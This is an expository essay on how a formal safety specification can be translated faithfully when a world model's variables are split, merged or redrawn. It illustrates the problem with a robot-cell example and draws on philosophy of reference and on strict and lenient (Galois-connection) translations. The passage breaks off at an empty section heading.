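# Re-expressing a formal safety specification when the world model's variables change

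## How a specification depends on the variables of its world model

Engineers use formal verification to prove mathematically that a system, such as an aircraft controller or medical-device software, meets a stated requirement. The proof is always about a model, which is a mathematical description of the system and its surroundings, with variables such as speed, temperature or whether a door is open. The requirement has to use those same variables, because the model contains nothing else for it to refer to.

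People revise world models when they discover that one variable covered two different quantities, drop a distinction that made computation too slow, or move the line between two categories. A requirement about the world may still be sensible after such a change, but it is written in the old model's variables and must be re-expressed in the new ones without changing what it demands. Logicians, database engineers, software modellers, curators of biomedical ontologies and medical coders have each met some form of this problem. It now comes up in AI safety too, because some researchers want AI systems to carry proofs of safety, and those proofs will rest on models that people keep revising.

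### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of approaches with three components. The family includes Safeguarded AI, Dalrymple's agenda at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The *world model* is a mathematical description of the possible states of an AI system and its surroundings, and of how they change. The *safety specification* is a formal statement, in the world model's variables, of which states or courses of events are acceptable. The *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or at least bounds the probability that it fails. The paper criticizes testing, the usual alternative, because testers can work for months and still miss a serious failure. A proof covers all the cases in the world model, but not cases the model leaves out.

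Their appendix puts this in symbols. A policy π is how the AI system chooses actions, given what it has observed and done so far. A world model m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and the next observation. A specification ψ takes a policy and a world model and returns a number ψ(π, m) between 0 and 1, which the verifier computes or estimates. For a factory robot, ψ(π, m) might be the lowest probability the model allows that a full shift passes without a broken rule. A specification in this sense is therefore defined only for world models built on one particular set of states.

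Dalrymple and colleagues also require the world model to describe the world in enough detail to express the specification. A model with no variable for doors, for example, cannot express a rule about doors. They don't require unlimited detail, because a coarser model can make some specifications easier to write and some proofs more tractable. But a coarser model also predicts less accurately, so engineers have ongoing reasons both to split variables and to merge them.

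How often a world model's variables will change is uncertain, but the first model seems unlikely to be the last. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety by design as a research area. It describes sound abstractions of physical laws, one kind of world model with formal guarantees, as still challenging to construct. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that, as they act, refine a predictive model and build the symbolic abstraction used for verification. Under that proposal, the variables could change while the system is in use.

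### Vocabulary, atomic predicates and interpretation

Logicians distinguish the symbols of a language from what they stand for. A model's *vocabulary* (logicians say "signature") is the set of variables and other symbols available for writing statements about it. An *atomic predicate* is one of the smallest statements that can be true or false, such as "speed is fast". Words like "and", "not" and "if" build longer statements from atomic predicates and keep the same meaning in every model. *A Tableau Method for the Realizability and Synthesis of Reactive Safety Specifications* (2022) builds specifications in this way. Its atomic predicates are either variables that are true or false, or equations x = c, where x is a variable with a fixed list of values and c is one of those values.

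An *interpretation* assigns each symbol what it stands for. Without one, "if near is yes, speed is not fast" is neither true nor false. For a safety specification, the assignment has two stages. The first maps "near is yes" to the set of model states in which the variable near has the value yes, which a computer can do. In the second, a person has to define what near means on the factory floor, because a formula can't determine that.

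Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, calls the link to the factory floor a designation, which pairs a formal term with an informal rule for recognising the thing in the world. In University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a student glossary drawn from a paper by Jackson and Pamela Zave, a designation describes the meaning of an *atomic* term. The description has to be given for atomic terms because longer statements get their meaning from them, so a change in what an atomic term means also changes the meaning of every statement built from it.

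Jackson's example of a badly chosen atom, or basic term, is "flight" in airline software. There is no firm answer to whether an airline can split one flight into two legs with different planes, or combine two flights into one. He therefore doesn't treat flight as basic, and instead defines a "trip" from take-offs and landings, which anyone can observe. This approach will prevent some problems but not all, because by Jackson's account a recognition rule is never perfect and only has to be good enough for the world during the system's lifetime.

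### A robot in a cell

Take a robot arm on a wheeled base, working in a fenced cell that has a gate and a door. The world model has four variables:

- speed: stopped, slow or fast
- near: yes if a person is within 2 m of the robot's base, otherwise no
- gate: open or shut
- door: open or shut

That makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 states. The safety specification consists of two rules:

- Rule A: when near is yes, speed is not fast.
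- Rule B: when gate is open, speed is stopped.

Rule A excludes 4 of the 24 states and Rule B excludes 8. Two states break both rules, so 14 remain acceptable. Neither rule mentions the door.

### Splitting speed

Suppose the engineers decide that one variable can't describe an arm moving on a moving base. They replace *speed* with *base speed* and *arm speed*, each of which can be stopped, slow or fast. Both rules are now ill-formed because they use *speed*, which is no longer in the vocabulary, and any tool that reads them will report an error.

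The ambiguity appears when someone tries to repair them. Base and arm speed have nine combinations, and the number that the rules permit depends on what "speed" should now mean:

| What "speed" now means | Combinations Rule A permits when near is yes | Combinations Rule B permits when gate is open |
|---|---|---|
| Base speed | 6 | 3 |
| Arm speed | 6 | 3 |
| The faster of the two | 4 | 1 |
| The slower of the two | 8 | 5 |

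An engineer who decides that the robot counts as fast only when base and arm are both fast gets the last reading, silly as it looks. The right reading may not be in the table. If the old variable measured the gripper's speed over the floor, a slow base and a slow arm moving in the same direction could add up to fast, and the new categories would no longer determine the old value. The text of the rules doesn't settle this, but a record of what the old variable measured might.

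A split can also go wrong without an error message. If the engineers add a variable for arm speed and keep the old name, speed, for the base alone, both rules still parse, but neither limits the arm's speed.

### Merging gate and door

Merging gate and door in the original model into a single variable, *access*, shrinks the model from 24 states to 12. Access is open when either the gate or the door is open. Rule A is unaffected, but Rule B is now ill-formed because it refers to "gate", which is no longer a variable in the model.

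The obvious repair, "when access is open, speed is stopped", is well-formed but stricter than Rule B. Access is open when the gate, the door, or both are open. Rule B allowed the robot to move when only the door was open, but the repaired rule forbids it. If people use the door all day, the robot will stand still for much of the day. Dropping the rule instead would let the robot run with the gate open.

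"Only the gate is open" and "only the door is open" are now the same state, but Rule B treated them differently, so no rule written in the new variables can match Rule B on both. A strict translation counts a new state as safe only if it has old counterparts and all of them were safe, so it stops the robot here. A lenient translation requires only one safe counterpart, so it lets the robot run. In the terms of Dalrymple and colleagues, the merged model no longer has the detail needed to express the specification.

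### Redrawing near

The last revision again starts from the original model and keeps every name. The engineers change only the designation of near, which used to mean that a person was within 2 m of the robot's base and now means that a person is within 1 m of any moving part.

Rule A doesn't change by a single character. It parses, and the verifier accepts it as input. But the boundary has moved in both directions:

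- A person stands 1.5 m from the base while the robot drives fast with its arm folded on the far side. Near was yes and is now no, so Rule A used to forbid this and now permits it.
- A person stands 3 m from the base and the arm stretches 2.5 m towards them at speed, which puts the gripper half a metre away. Near was no and is now yes, so Rule A used to permit this and now forbids it.

When the robot is stopped, none of its parts are moving, so the variable "near" has the value "no" even if a person has a hand on the gripper. A controller that checks "near" before starting the robot would therefore allow it to move.

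The new category is a reasonable one. ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), a technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people, defines its protective separation distance as running from "any moving hazardous part" of the robot system to any human. But whoever wrote Rule A had the old boundary in mind, and nobody has asked whether the rule is still right for the new one. In practice, the change might not look like a change to the model. *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells*, by Marvel and Norcross, describes cells in which external observer systems monitor speed and distance. If the value of near comes from such a system, a software update could change what counts as near without changing the text of the specification.

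A rule that stays well-formed when the world model's variables change is more dangerous than one that breaks. If a symbol is missing, the verifier stops and somebody has to investigate. If the repair is ambiguous, somebody has to choose one, even if they choose badly. But if a category is redrawn and keeps its name, the verifier reports no error, nobody has to make a decision, and the final certificate looks the same as before.

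Jackson describes a real case in which a term was used for something other than what it meant, though the cause was a faulty implementation rather than a revision. Before the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a control panel indicator showed that a valve was shut when it was open. The indicator was tracking whether current was flowing in the electromagnet that operated the valve. Jackson argues that the lack of an explicit designation for "valve shut" made the mistake easy, and he counts the false indication as a contributory cause of the accident. He also explains why careful readers tend to miss such mistakes. Without a designation, they guess a term's meaning from the surrounding statements, and when a statement looks false, they change their guess instead of questioning the statement.

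### Why the old proof does not carry over

Suppose the verifier had proved Rule A in the original model. The proof might have started from the fact that the robot slows down when a scanner on its base detects anyone within 3 m. The model limits how quickly a person and the base can approach each other, so the robot is already slow by the time they are 2 m apart. Therefore, near is never yes while speed is fast.

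Now suppose near is measured from the robot's moving parts instead of its base. A person stands 3.4 m from the base, beyond the scanner's range. The arm swings round fast and the gripper comes within 0.9 m of them. Near is yes while speed is fast, so the robot has broken Rule A. Every step of the old proof was valid, but it assumed that near becomes yes only when a person and the base approach each other, and the new definition makes that assumption false.

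*When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) states that formal guarantees are precise but hold only relative to the specification and a system model. The old proof established something about ψ(π, m). A split or a merge changes the set of states, so ψ is undefined for the new model m′ until someone writes a new specification. After a redrawing, the 24 states keep their labels and ψ(π, m′) is defined, but nobody has calculated it yet. If the engineers change the sensor and forget to update m, the verifier will return the old certificate again.

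Dalrymple and colleagues allow for faulty world models. In their simple example, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe over n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is about 90% when ε = 0.001 and n = 100. This bound accounts for mistaken predictions but not for a predicate whose meaning has changed. A policy could satisfy the redrawn Rule A in a flawless model and still drive fast 1.5 m from a person.

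### The easy changes, and the questions that remain

Renaming a variable causes hardly any trouble. If the engineers rename "speed" to "velocity" throughout, each old statement has exactly one new counterpart with the same meaning, and the same substitution converts the old proof line by line. The only condition is that the new name isn't already in use, because renaming "gate" to "door" in a model that already has a "door" would accidentally merge the two variables.

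Adding a variable without changing the existing ones is nearly as easy. If the model gains a variable for a warning lamp, which is either on or off, the 24 states become 48. Each new state matches exactly one old state when the lamp is ignored, and Rules A and B hold in the new state exactly when they held in the old one. The proof also remains valid, provided the lamp doesn't affect how the old variables change. If a lit lamp switches the robot into a quicker mode, the rules keep their meaning but the proof must be redone.

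For a split, a merge or a redrawn category, the engineers need a *correspondence*, a function or relation that pairs each new state with the old states it may stand for. They then have to work out how to use it to translate the old specification, particularly where one new state matches several old ones that the rules treated differently. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) ranks a related problem, translating requirements into formal specifications that keep their meaning, among the top open problems in its field. The engineers also have to work out what anyone can check about a translation and what they have to take on trust.

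## What a term referred to before its category was split

After engineers replace "speed" with base speed and arm speed, they might try to repair the rules by finding out what "speed" originally meant. If it meant base speed, for example, they only have to write "base speed" in the rules. But if it never had such a specific meaning, the engineers won't find one in the old documents, and somebody has to choose.

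Scientists also discover that one word covered two things, and philosophers of science have argued for decades about what such a word referred to before the discovery. Much of the argument has been about the word "mass".

### Newton's "mass"

Newton's physics has one quantity called mass, but Einstein's special theory of relativity has two that the word could refer to. A body's *proper mass*, m, is the mass it has at rest, and every observer assigns it the same value. Its *relativistic mass* is m/√(1 − v²/c²), where v is the body's speed and c the speed of light. At 60% of the speed of light, a body with a proper mass of 1 kg has a relativistic mass of 1.25 kg.

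Hartry Field's *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973) asks which of the two Newtonians had been talking about. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Each candidate fits one Newtonian belief and conflicts with another. Newtonians held that a body's mass doesn't depend on its speed, which is true only of proper mass. They also held that momentum is mass times velocity, which is true only of relativistic mass.
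2. Nothing that Newtonians said or measured favours one candidate over the other. At 30 km/s, roughly the Earth's speed around the Sun, the two differ by about five parts in a billion.
3. "Mass" wasn't an empty word like "phlogiston", the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. Newtonians used "mass" to say true things, such as that the Earth has more of it than the Moon.

Field concludes that "mass" did not determinately refer to either quantity. In the wording of the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it "partially refers" to both, a relation also called partial denotation. Iikawa and Sasaki, in *Temporal Externalist Descriptivism on Natural Kind Terms*, stress that Field still counts this as successful reference.

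Under partial denotation, an old statement is true if it is true for both candidate referents, false if it is false for both, and otherwise neither true nor false.

| Newtonian statement | Read as proper mass | Read as relativistic mass | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Earth has more mass than the Moon | true | true | true |
| A body's mass doesn't depend on its speed | true | false | neither |
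| Momentum is mass times velocity | false | true | neither |
| Force is mass times acceleration at every speed | false | false | false |

Physicists now mostly use "mass" for proper mass, but that doesn't tell us what Newtonians meant by the word, so it doesn't refute the second premise. In the translation Petkov gives in *On Relativistic Mass*, Einstein advised people to keep to "rest mass" because relativistic mass has no clear definition, but this too is about how to use the word now.

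Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, was more pessimistic than Field. In a passage quoted by Norton (2017), in *Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces*, Kuhn holds that Newton's terms and Einstein's have different physical referents, even where the words are the same. If he is right, Newton's "mass" referred to neither proper mass nor relativistic mass. Norton replies that a faulty description can still pick out the right thing when there are no other candidates close to it. If coins weigh about 5 g each and a bag of them weighs 51 g, the bag contains ten coins, because it can't contain 10.2. He thinks "mass" kept its referent in the same way. This reply works fairly well against Kuhn, but it doesn't help to choose between proper and relativistic mass, because after a split there are always at least two close candidates.

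### Cases nobody foresaw

Field could list his candidates only because relativity had already supplied them. In 1945 the philosopher Friedrich Waismann made a more general point, that most terms have an *open texture*. People fix a term's use for the circumstances they expect, and they can't foresee every circumstance in which a statement would be true or false. Zeifert's *Rethinking Hart* mentions some of his examples, including a gigantic cat and radioactive gold. Waismann thought that anyone who met such a thing would hesitate over what to call it. Open texture is different from vagueness. "Heap" is vague because people already use it inconsistently for ordinary piles, whereas "gold" may cause no trouble until a strange sample turns up.

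"Mother" is a closer parallel to "speed" because its category did split. The woman who produced the egg and the woman who carried the pregnancy were always the same person until doctors learned to transfer eggs from one woman to another. Asking which of the two the word meant all along is fruitless, since nobody who used it had needed to tell them apart.

*Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* objects that Waismann doesn't properly separate questions of meaning from questions of knowledge. The engineers need to keep these apart to know whether searching the archive could help. An old manual or wiring diagram may reveal what "speed" meant if it had a definite meaning that everyone has forgotten, but not if it never had one.

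Waismann made an exception for mathematical concepts, which he thought were closed. Shapiro (2025) argues that this isn't quite right. Even if it were, the exception would cover only part of a specification. Inside the world model, "speed is fast" picks out a definite set of states, but the designation that ties it to the factory floor is as open as "gold".

### The islanders and the aeroplane

Mark Wilson's *Predicate Meets Property* (1982) describes a term whose later use depends on luck. In Iikawa and Sasaki's retelling, a group of druids drifted to a desert island in ancient times, and their descendants still speak something like Old English. When an aeroplane flies over, they call it a bird. If they had first found it crashed, they would have called it a house. Wilson argues that a word works within a certain range. Among the things the islanders had met, "bird" applied only to birds,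 but whether it also applied to aeroplanes was indeterminate until they saw one.

Jackman (1999), in *We Live Forwards but Understand Backwards*, adapts the story and draws a different conclusion. His islander, Edwin, calls birds "aves" and believes that all aves are alive and that only aves can fly. If Edwin first sees planes in the air, he counts them as aves and later gives up the belief that all aves are alive. If he first sees them on the ground, he doesn't count them as aves and later gives up the belief that only aves can fly. Either way, Edwin thinks he has always meant the same thing by the word. Jackman thinks Edwin is right, because later usage helps determine what a word meant earlier.

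Jackman also has an example from zoology. Around 1820 naturalists introduced the name "Grant's zebra" for a zebra found in Kenya, and a few years later "Chapman's zebra" for one found in what is now Zimbabwe. They later discovered that the two interbreed near the Zambezi and shade into each other. If naturalists had explored the Zambezi first, Jackman argues, "Grant's zebra" would probably have become the name of the whole species. The Kenyan animals have striped feet and the Zimbabwean ones don't. So "Grant's zebra has striped feet", said in 1820, is true given what happened next, but it would have been false if naturalists had explored the Zambezi first.

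On Jackman's view, then, the term always meant one successor, although which one depended on events that hadn't yet happened. In *Temporal externalism, conceptual continuity, meaning, and use*, Jackman defends this by noting that people credit past speakers with more definite meanings than past usage can support. He argues that either later usage also helps determine what words mean, or usage isn't what gives words their meaning. *Do Semantics Properties Involve the Future?* calls the position untenable because it requires attributing to Edwin a standing belief about aves that already allows for events he can't anticipate.

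A more practical difficulty for someone repairing a specification is that if the engineers' own choice helps determine what "speed" always meant, almost any choice will count as faithful. Jackman excludes readings that discard too much of the old usage, but base speed and arm speed could both pass that test. Iikawa and Sasaki, who defend a related view, add that later speakers can be wrong about how earlier speakers described the thing. Engineers who say that "speed" always meant arm speed are mistaken if the old manual describes it as the speed of the wheels. This rules out some bad readings but may still leave several.

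### Natural kinds and the case of jade

Other philosophers think that the world can settle the matter without waiting for later usage. In the approach of Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, as Martí, in *The Semantics of Natural Kind Terms*, summarizes it, facts that a competent speaker doesn't grasp can help determine what the speaker's words refer to. (Hacking argues that the two men ended up with very different theories, though both denied that a description gives such words their meaning.)

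Putnam imagined a planet with a liquid that seems just like water but has a different chemical composition. In the 16th century nobody could have told the two apart. Putnam held that people on Earth still meant H₂O by "water", because H₂O was the substance around them when they used the word. Water is a *natural kind*, a grouping that exists whether or not anyone has noticed it. If an old term named a natural kind, it meant one thing all along, and scientists can discover what that was.

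The main objection is the "qua problem". A sample belongs to several kinds, so pointing at it doesn't determine which kind the speaker is naming. In Norton's example, someone points at a furry animal and says "cat", and the word could cover cats, furry things or all living things. The speaker has to add a description to pick out one kind, but 16th-century descriptions of water fitted both liquids.

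Jade makes a good test because it is a historical case. The word now covers two different minerals, nephrite and jadeite. According to Barnes (2018), nephrite was available in China, while jadeite arrived from Burma after 1784. A blog post, *contra to putnams twin earth* (2009), says that the Chinese could tell by touch that jadeite was a different material, called it "new jade", and used it much as they had used nephrite. The post recommends Joseph LaPorte's book on natural kinds for the details.

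If a natural kind had fixed the meaning of "jade", the word would have meant nephrite, and people who knew that jadeite was a different stone should have refused to call it jade. But they did call it jade. Iikawa and Sasaki recount that in the 18th century people identified gold as the metal that only aqua regia, a mixture of acids, could dissolve. Platinum passed the same test, but people distinguished it from gold and didn't call it gold. People knew in both cases that the substances were really different, yet they extended the name only to jadeite, so the difference alone can't have determined whether they extended it.

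A defender could say that "jade" changed its meaning. Longy, in *Do we need two notions of natural kind*, holds that it functioned like the name of a natural kind until the 1860s. The defender could instead say that it never named one, since Barnes notes that the Chinese word *yu*, usually translated as "jade", traditionally meant beautiful stones worth carving. Either reply could be correct, but supporting it requires evidence of how people used the word, so an engineer who hopes that facts about the world will settle what a term referred to still has to research its use.

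### What "speed" meant

"Speed" in the robot's world model isn't a natural kind, but its causal history may still help show what it referred to. If the old values came from a counter on the wheels, base speed caused every reading, which is a good reason to think that "speed" meant base speed. But the qua problem arises again. If the arm stayed folded whenever the robot drove, the speed of the base was also the speed of the robot's fastest part. Whoever wrote Rule A to protect people may well have meant the fastest part, and the counter would have given the same readings either way.

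Now suppose a person is near, the base is fast and the arm is slow. The three answers treat this state differently:

- If "speed" always meant one successor, Rule A already has a verdict. It forbids the state if that successor is base speed and permits it if it is arm speed. The engineers have to find out which.
- If "speed" partially denoted both, "speed is not fast" is neither true nor false here, and Rule A gives no verdict. It still gives one wherever the candidates agree, so it forbids the state in which both are fast.
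- If nothing was settled, the author of Rule A never considered a robot that drives and reaches at once. The engineers aren't reporting an old meaning when they extend the rule to that case. They are making a new rule, and should say so.

The evidence from jade and gold favours looking for a record first and treating whatever it leaves open as a decision. If nobody records that decision, later readers may mistake it for the original meaning. Metapsychology's review of Wilson's later book *Wandering Significance* describes what he calls "property-dragging", in which a predicate shifts imperceptibly to a new attribute while its users may believe they are following precedent.

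Old data may not help with the decision. Schurz (2011), in *Structural correspondence, indirect reference, and partial truth*, presents a theorem that, under natural conditions, the expressions responsible for an old theory's success correspond to expressions in its successor, within the domain where both theories succeed. The paper illustrates this with classical and relativistic mass. Rivat, in *How theoretical terms effectively refer*, similarly ties reference to the range over which the old theory was accurate. For the robot, that range might be years of driving with the arm folded. The candidates differ only when the robot starts doing something new, and the old logs contain no examples of that.

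### Accepting only what holds on every reading

The engineers can put off choosing a meaning by permitting a state only if the specification holds on every candidate meaning. Jackman similarly calls a statement "settled" true at a given moment if it is true in every history that passes through that moment, however usage later develops.

If the candidates are base speed and arm speed, the cautious rule gives the same results as reading "speed" as the faster of the two. The cautious rule is the strict translation if the correspondence pairs each new state with one old state per candidate. Engineers can use the rule without knowing which candidate is right, because the robot will not break the old rule as long as one of them is.

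The cautious rule prevents the robot from doing some useful work. If "speed" meant base speed, Rule B allowed the arm to keep working with the gate open as long as the base stood still, but the cautious rule stops the arm too.

It is also easy to misapply, because the caution has to cover whole rules. Applying it only to the predicate "speed is fast" produces the slower-of-the-two reading. Rule A requires that speed is *not* fast, so it would then permit a fast base next to a person if the arm is slow. A tool also can't judge a long statement by checking its parts separately. When the base is fast and the arm is slow, "speed is fast or speed is not fast" holds on both readings, although neither half holds on both.

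Partial reference also causes problems for old records. Iikawa and Sasaki object that under it, a 16th-century speaker who called the other liquid in Putnam's thought experiment "water" said something indeterminate, when we would like to say it was false. Similarly, if an incident log entry reads "speed was not fast", an investigator who learns that the base was fast and the arm slow can no longer call the entry true or false.

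The most serious limitation is that the rule covers only the candidates on the list. The gripper's speed over the floor isn't on it, so the cautious rule lets the base and arm both move slowly beside a person, even when their combined motion makes the gripper fast. If the engineers added gripper speed to the list, they would have to forbid every state in which the base and arm are both slow, because the categories don't show which of those states are dangerous. That would reduce the combinations permitted near a person from four to three, and the engineers still couldn't tell from the rule itself whether the list was complete.

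## Exact, strict and lenient translations of a predicate

Once engineers have decided which old states each new state may stand for, much of the remaining work is calculation. Deriving that correspondence from the two models is a separate problem. A predicate such as "speed is not fast" defines a set of states, and so does a whole specification. Let S be the set of old states that the specification permits, and let C(n) be the set of counterparts of a new state n, meaning the old states that n may stand for. A translation of the specification is a set of new states. How hard it is to find the right set depends on whether C(n) contains one old state, several or none.

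### One old state for each new state

If every new state has exactly one old counterpart, the correspondence is a function f from new states to old ones. The translated specification permits a new state n exactly when the old specification permitted f(n). The set of permitted new states, f⁻¹(S) = {n : f(n) ∈ S}, is called the *preimage* of S. This translation is exact because each new state has the same status, permitted or forbidden, as its one old counterpart. A tool can translate each atomic predicate separately and leave every "and", "or" and "not" where it was.

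Splitting speed gives such a function as soon as someone says which old speed each pair of new speeds stands for. The new model has 9 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 72 states, and three of the readings of "speed" considered earlier give these totals:

| What f returns | Pairs that count as "not fast" (of 9) | States that satisfy Rules A and B (of 72) |
|---|---|---|
| The faster of the two speeds | 4 | 30 |
| The base's speed | 6 | 42 |
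| The slower of the two speeds | 8 | 54 |

All three translations are exact, and a proof checker would accept them all, but the last permits 24 more states than the first. The difference comes entirely from f, which reflects a decision about what "speed" meant, so a reviewer should spend more time on f than on the formulas.

### Several old states for one new state

In a merge, each old state turns into one new state, but a new state may have several counterparts. *Seven Sketches in Compositionality* (2018), an introduction to applied category theory, explains the situation with apples in buckets. Someone chooses some of the apples. They can then pick out the buckets that hold at least one chosen apple, or the buckets in which every apple is a chosen one. With old states as apples and new states as buckets, these are the two candidate translations:

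- Lenient: {n : some state in C(n) is in S}
- Strict: {n : every state in C(n) is in S}

Speed, gate and door have 12 combinations, and Rule B permits eight of them: the six with the gate shut, and the two with the gate open and the robot stopped. After the engineers merge gate and door into *access*, which is open when either is open, speed and access have six combinations.

| New state | Counterparts that Rule B permitted | Strict | Lenient |
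|---|---|---|---|
| Access shut, any speed (3 states) | 1 of 1 in each case | permits | permits |
| Access open, stopped | 3 of 3 | permits | permits |
| Access open, slow | 1 of 3 | forbids | permits |
| Access open, fast | 1 of 3 | forbids | permits |

The strict translation permits four of the six states. The lenient one permits all six, so Rule B has vanished.

Better wording can't improve on either result, because of a property called an *adjunction* or Galois connection. For any set T of new states:

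- T lies inside the strict translation exactly when every counterpart of every state in T was safe.
- The lenient translation lies inside T exactly when T includes the new version of every safe old state.

The strict translation is the most permissive new rule that permits nothing the old rule forbade, and the lenient translation is the most restrictive new rule that forbids nothing the old rule permitted. There are 64 ways to mark six states as permitted or forbidden. Sixteen of them permit nothing that Rule B forbade, and the strict translation is the one that permits the most states.

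*Logic and Categories As Tools For Building Theories* (2012) credits the mathematician Lawvere with the insight that "some" and "all" stand in this relation to substitution. Database engineers have a version of the same three operations for moving data between schemas, and *Relational Foundations For Functorial Data Migration* (Spivak and Wisnesky, 2015) builds it into a query language.

When both rules are translated back into the old variables, the strict rule permits 6 of the 8 states originally permitted. It forbids the two in which the robot moves while only the door is open. The lenient rule permits all 12 states, including the four that Rule B was meant to prevent.

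The strict translation is safer for a rule about what the robot may do, but the lenient one is safer for an assumption about the surroundings. Suppose the old proof assumed that nobody is near while the gate is shut. The lenient translation is that nobody is near while access is shut, which is reasonable. The strict translation is that nobody is ever near, because "access open" might mean that only the door is open, and the old assumption ruled out a person being near in that case. A verifier given the strict version could prove Rule A without considering any case where a person is near.

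### Testing whether a merge is exact

The strict and lenient translations of a predicate agree if, for every new state, the predicate has the same truth value in all the counterparts. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues (2000), in *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement*, use this as a test when they shrink a large model so that a computer can check it. In their terms, an atomic formula *respects* a merge if it has the same truth value in any two merged states. "Speed is stopped" respects the merge of gate and door, but "gate is open" doesn't, because "access open" covers states with the gate open and a state with the gate shut. For a finite model, a program can test this by comparing the states in each group.

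The test can also help engineers choose a merge. Neither Rule A nor Rule B mentions the door, so dropping the door variable altogether would have reduced the model from 24 states to 12 with both rules intact. Merging it with the gate saves exactly as many states and damages Rule B. (Dropping the door would still be a mistake if it affects how people enter the cell.)

Clarke and colleagues build their first merge by grouping states that agree on all the relevant atomic formulas. In a small example, this puts nine pairs of values into five groups. They label each merged state with every formula that holds in any of its original states, which is a lenient translation. This is safe only because they also require states that are merged together to agree on each formula. On a Fujitsu hardware design with about 500 latches, their program found a subtle error after abstracting 144 variables.

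Even when every atomic formula respects the merge, a failed proof in the merged model may not mean that the original system violates the specification. The paper's example is a traffic light whose green and yellow states have been merged into a single state, "go". The specification requires that the light always eventually turns red again, and the formula "the light is red" respects the merge. The real light passes from green to yellow to red, but the merged model also allows it to stay in "go" forever, so the verifier reports a violation that the real light can't produce. For specifications about what must happen in every possible course of events, the paper's theorem does guarantee that a successful proof in the merged model also holds in the original.

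### Calculating with formulas

A large model has too many states to list by hand. If the revision only drops a yes-or-no variable, we can derive the strict and lenient translations from the text of the rule instead. We write the rule once with the variable set to true and once with it set to false. Joining the two versions with "or" gives the lenient translation, and joining them with "and" gives the strict one.

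*Dual Forgetting Operators in the Context of Weakest Sufficient and Strongest Necessary* (Doherty and Szałas, 2023) illustrates this with a physical system that must maintain "low temperature or low pressure". The temperature sensor breaks, so the engineers have to drop temperature from the rule. If temperature is set to low, the rule is always true, and if it is set to not low, the rule becomes "low pressure". The lenient translation is therefore always true and places no constraint on the system, while the strict translation is "low pressure", which guarantees the original rule at any temperature.

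When the gate variable is dropped, the same method gives "speed is stopped" as the strict translation of Rule B, so the robot could never move. Keeping the merged variable *access* is much better than keeping neither gate nor door, because the robot can then work whenever both are shut.

The names in this literature can mislead a safety engineer. *Techniques for Measuring the Inferential Strength of Forgetting Policies* (2024) uses "strong forgetting" for the lenient operation, which gives the strongest statement that follows from the old rule, and "weak forgetting" for the strict one, which gives the weakest statement from which the old rule follows.

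The method also doubles the number of copies of the rule with each dropped variable, so dropping twenty gives about a million copies. Doherty and Szałas use a theorem of Ackermann's that often produces much shorter formulas, and they report that the strict version is typically easier to compute than the lenient one.

### Translating a rule in pieces

An exact translation can be done piece by piece, but a strict or lenient one generally can't. Suppose an engineer wants the strict version of Rule B and translates only its condition, "gate is open", strictly. No new state guarantees that the gate is open, since "access open" might mean the door. The condition is therefore never true, so the rule never applies and all six states are permissible, as in the lenient version.

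Negation causes this, because a state belongs to the strict translation of "not P" exactly when it falls outside the lenient translation of P. To make Rule B as a whole strict, the engineer has to translate its condition leniently, which gives "when access is open, speed is stopped".

A general result in *Seven Sketches in Compositionality* implies that strict translation preserves "and", while lenient translation preserves "or". Engineers can therefore translate several rules strictly, one at a time, and impose them all together. Doing this with lenient translation can permit too much. For example, suppose a Rule C requires the robot to be stopped when the door is open. Rule B's lenient translation permits a slow robot with access open because perhaps only the door is open, and Rule C's permits it because perhaps only the gate is open. However, no corresponding old state satisfies both rules.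 Combining the two rules before translating them gives an exact result, which permits only four of the six states.

Strict translation has the opposite weakness. An "or" statement can hold in every counterpart even though neither half holds in all of them, as with the two readings of "speed". *Logical Characterizations of Heap Abstractions* describes the same effect in program analysis, where evaluating a formula in parts can return "unknown" even though the whole formula is true in every state represented. It considers using theorem provers to evaluate the formula as a whole.

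### Redrawing near

"Near" used to mean within 2 m of the base and now means within 1 m of any moving part. A new "yes" may correspond to an old "yes" or an old "no", and so may a new "no". The old value doesn't determine the new one either, so the correspondence is a relation and not a function in either direction. The two formulas still apply. Bensalem, Graf and Lakhnech, in *Abstraction as the Key for Invariant Verification*, describe how a relation between two sets of states also yields a Galois connection, so the strict translation is still the most permissive safe one.

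Speed and near have six combinations, of which Rule A originally permitted five. Under the new definition one of the six, a stopped robot with a person near, can't occur, because a stopped robot has no moving parts. Each of the other five has two counterparts:

- If the robot is stopped or slow, both counterparts were safe, so both translations permit the state.
- If the robot is fast, one counterpart was safe and the other wasn't, whatever the new value of near. Strict forbids the state and lenient permits it.

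The strict translation forbids the robot from ever moving fast, even in an empty cell, while the lenient one always allows it. Neither translation depends on `near`, so the new variable carries no usable information for Rule A.

The remedy is to keep the measurements as variables in the new model, which would then include the person's distance to the base and to the nearest moving part. Every new state then determines the old value of near, so the preimage is exact, and the translated rule says that speed is not fast when the distance to the base is at most 2 m. This restores the old rule, including its failure to account for the arm's reach, but the engineers can now see both boundaries in one model and write a rule that uses either or both. If continuous distances make the proof too hard, they can store the old near as an extra yes-or-no variable, although that won't help when somebody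 moves the boundary again.

Real measurements have errors, which turn the function back into a relation. If the sensor can be wrong by up to 0.1 m, the true distance at a reading of 2.05 m may be on either side of the boundary. The strict translation forbids fast motion up to a reading of 2.1 m, which adds an ordinary safety margin, and the lenient one forbids it only up to 1.9 m. *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers* (2015) argues that in control systems, any method that assigns exactly one symbol to each state cannot be robust, because a small measurement error can put the measured state on the wrong side of a boundary.

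### Courses of events

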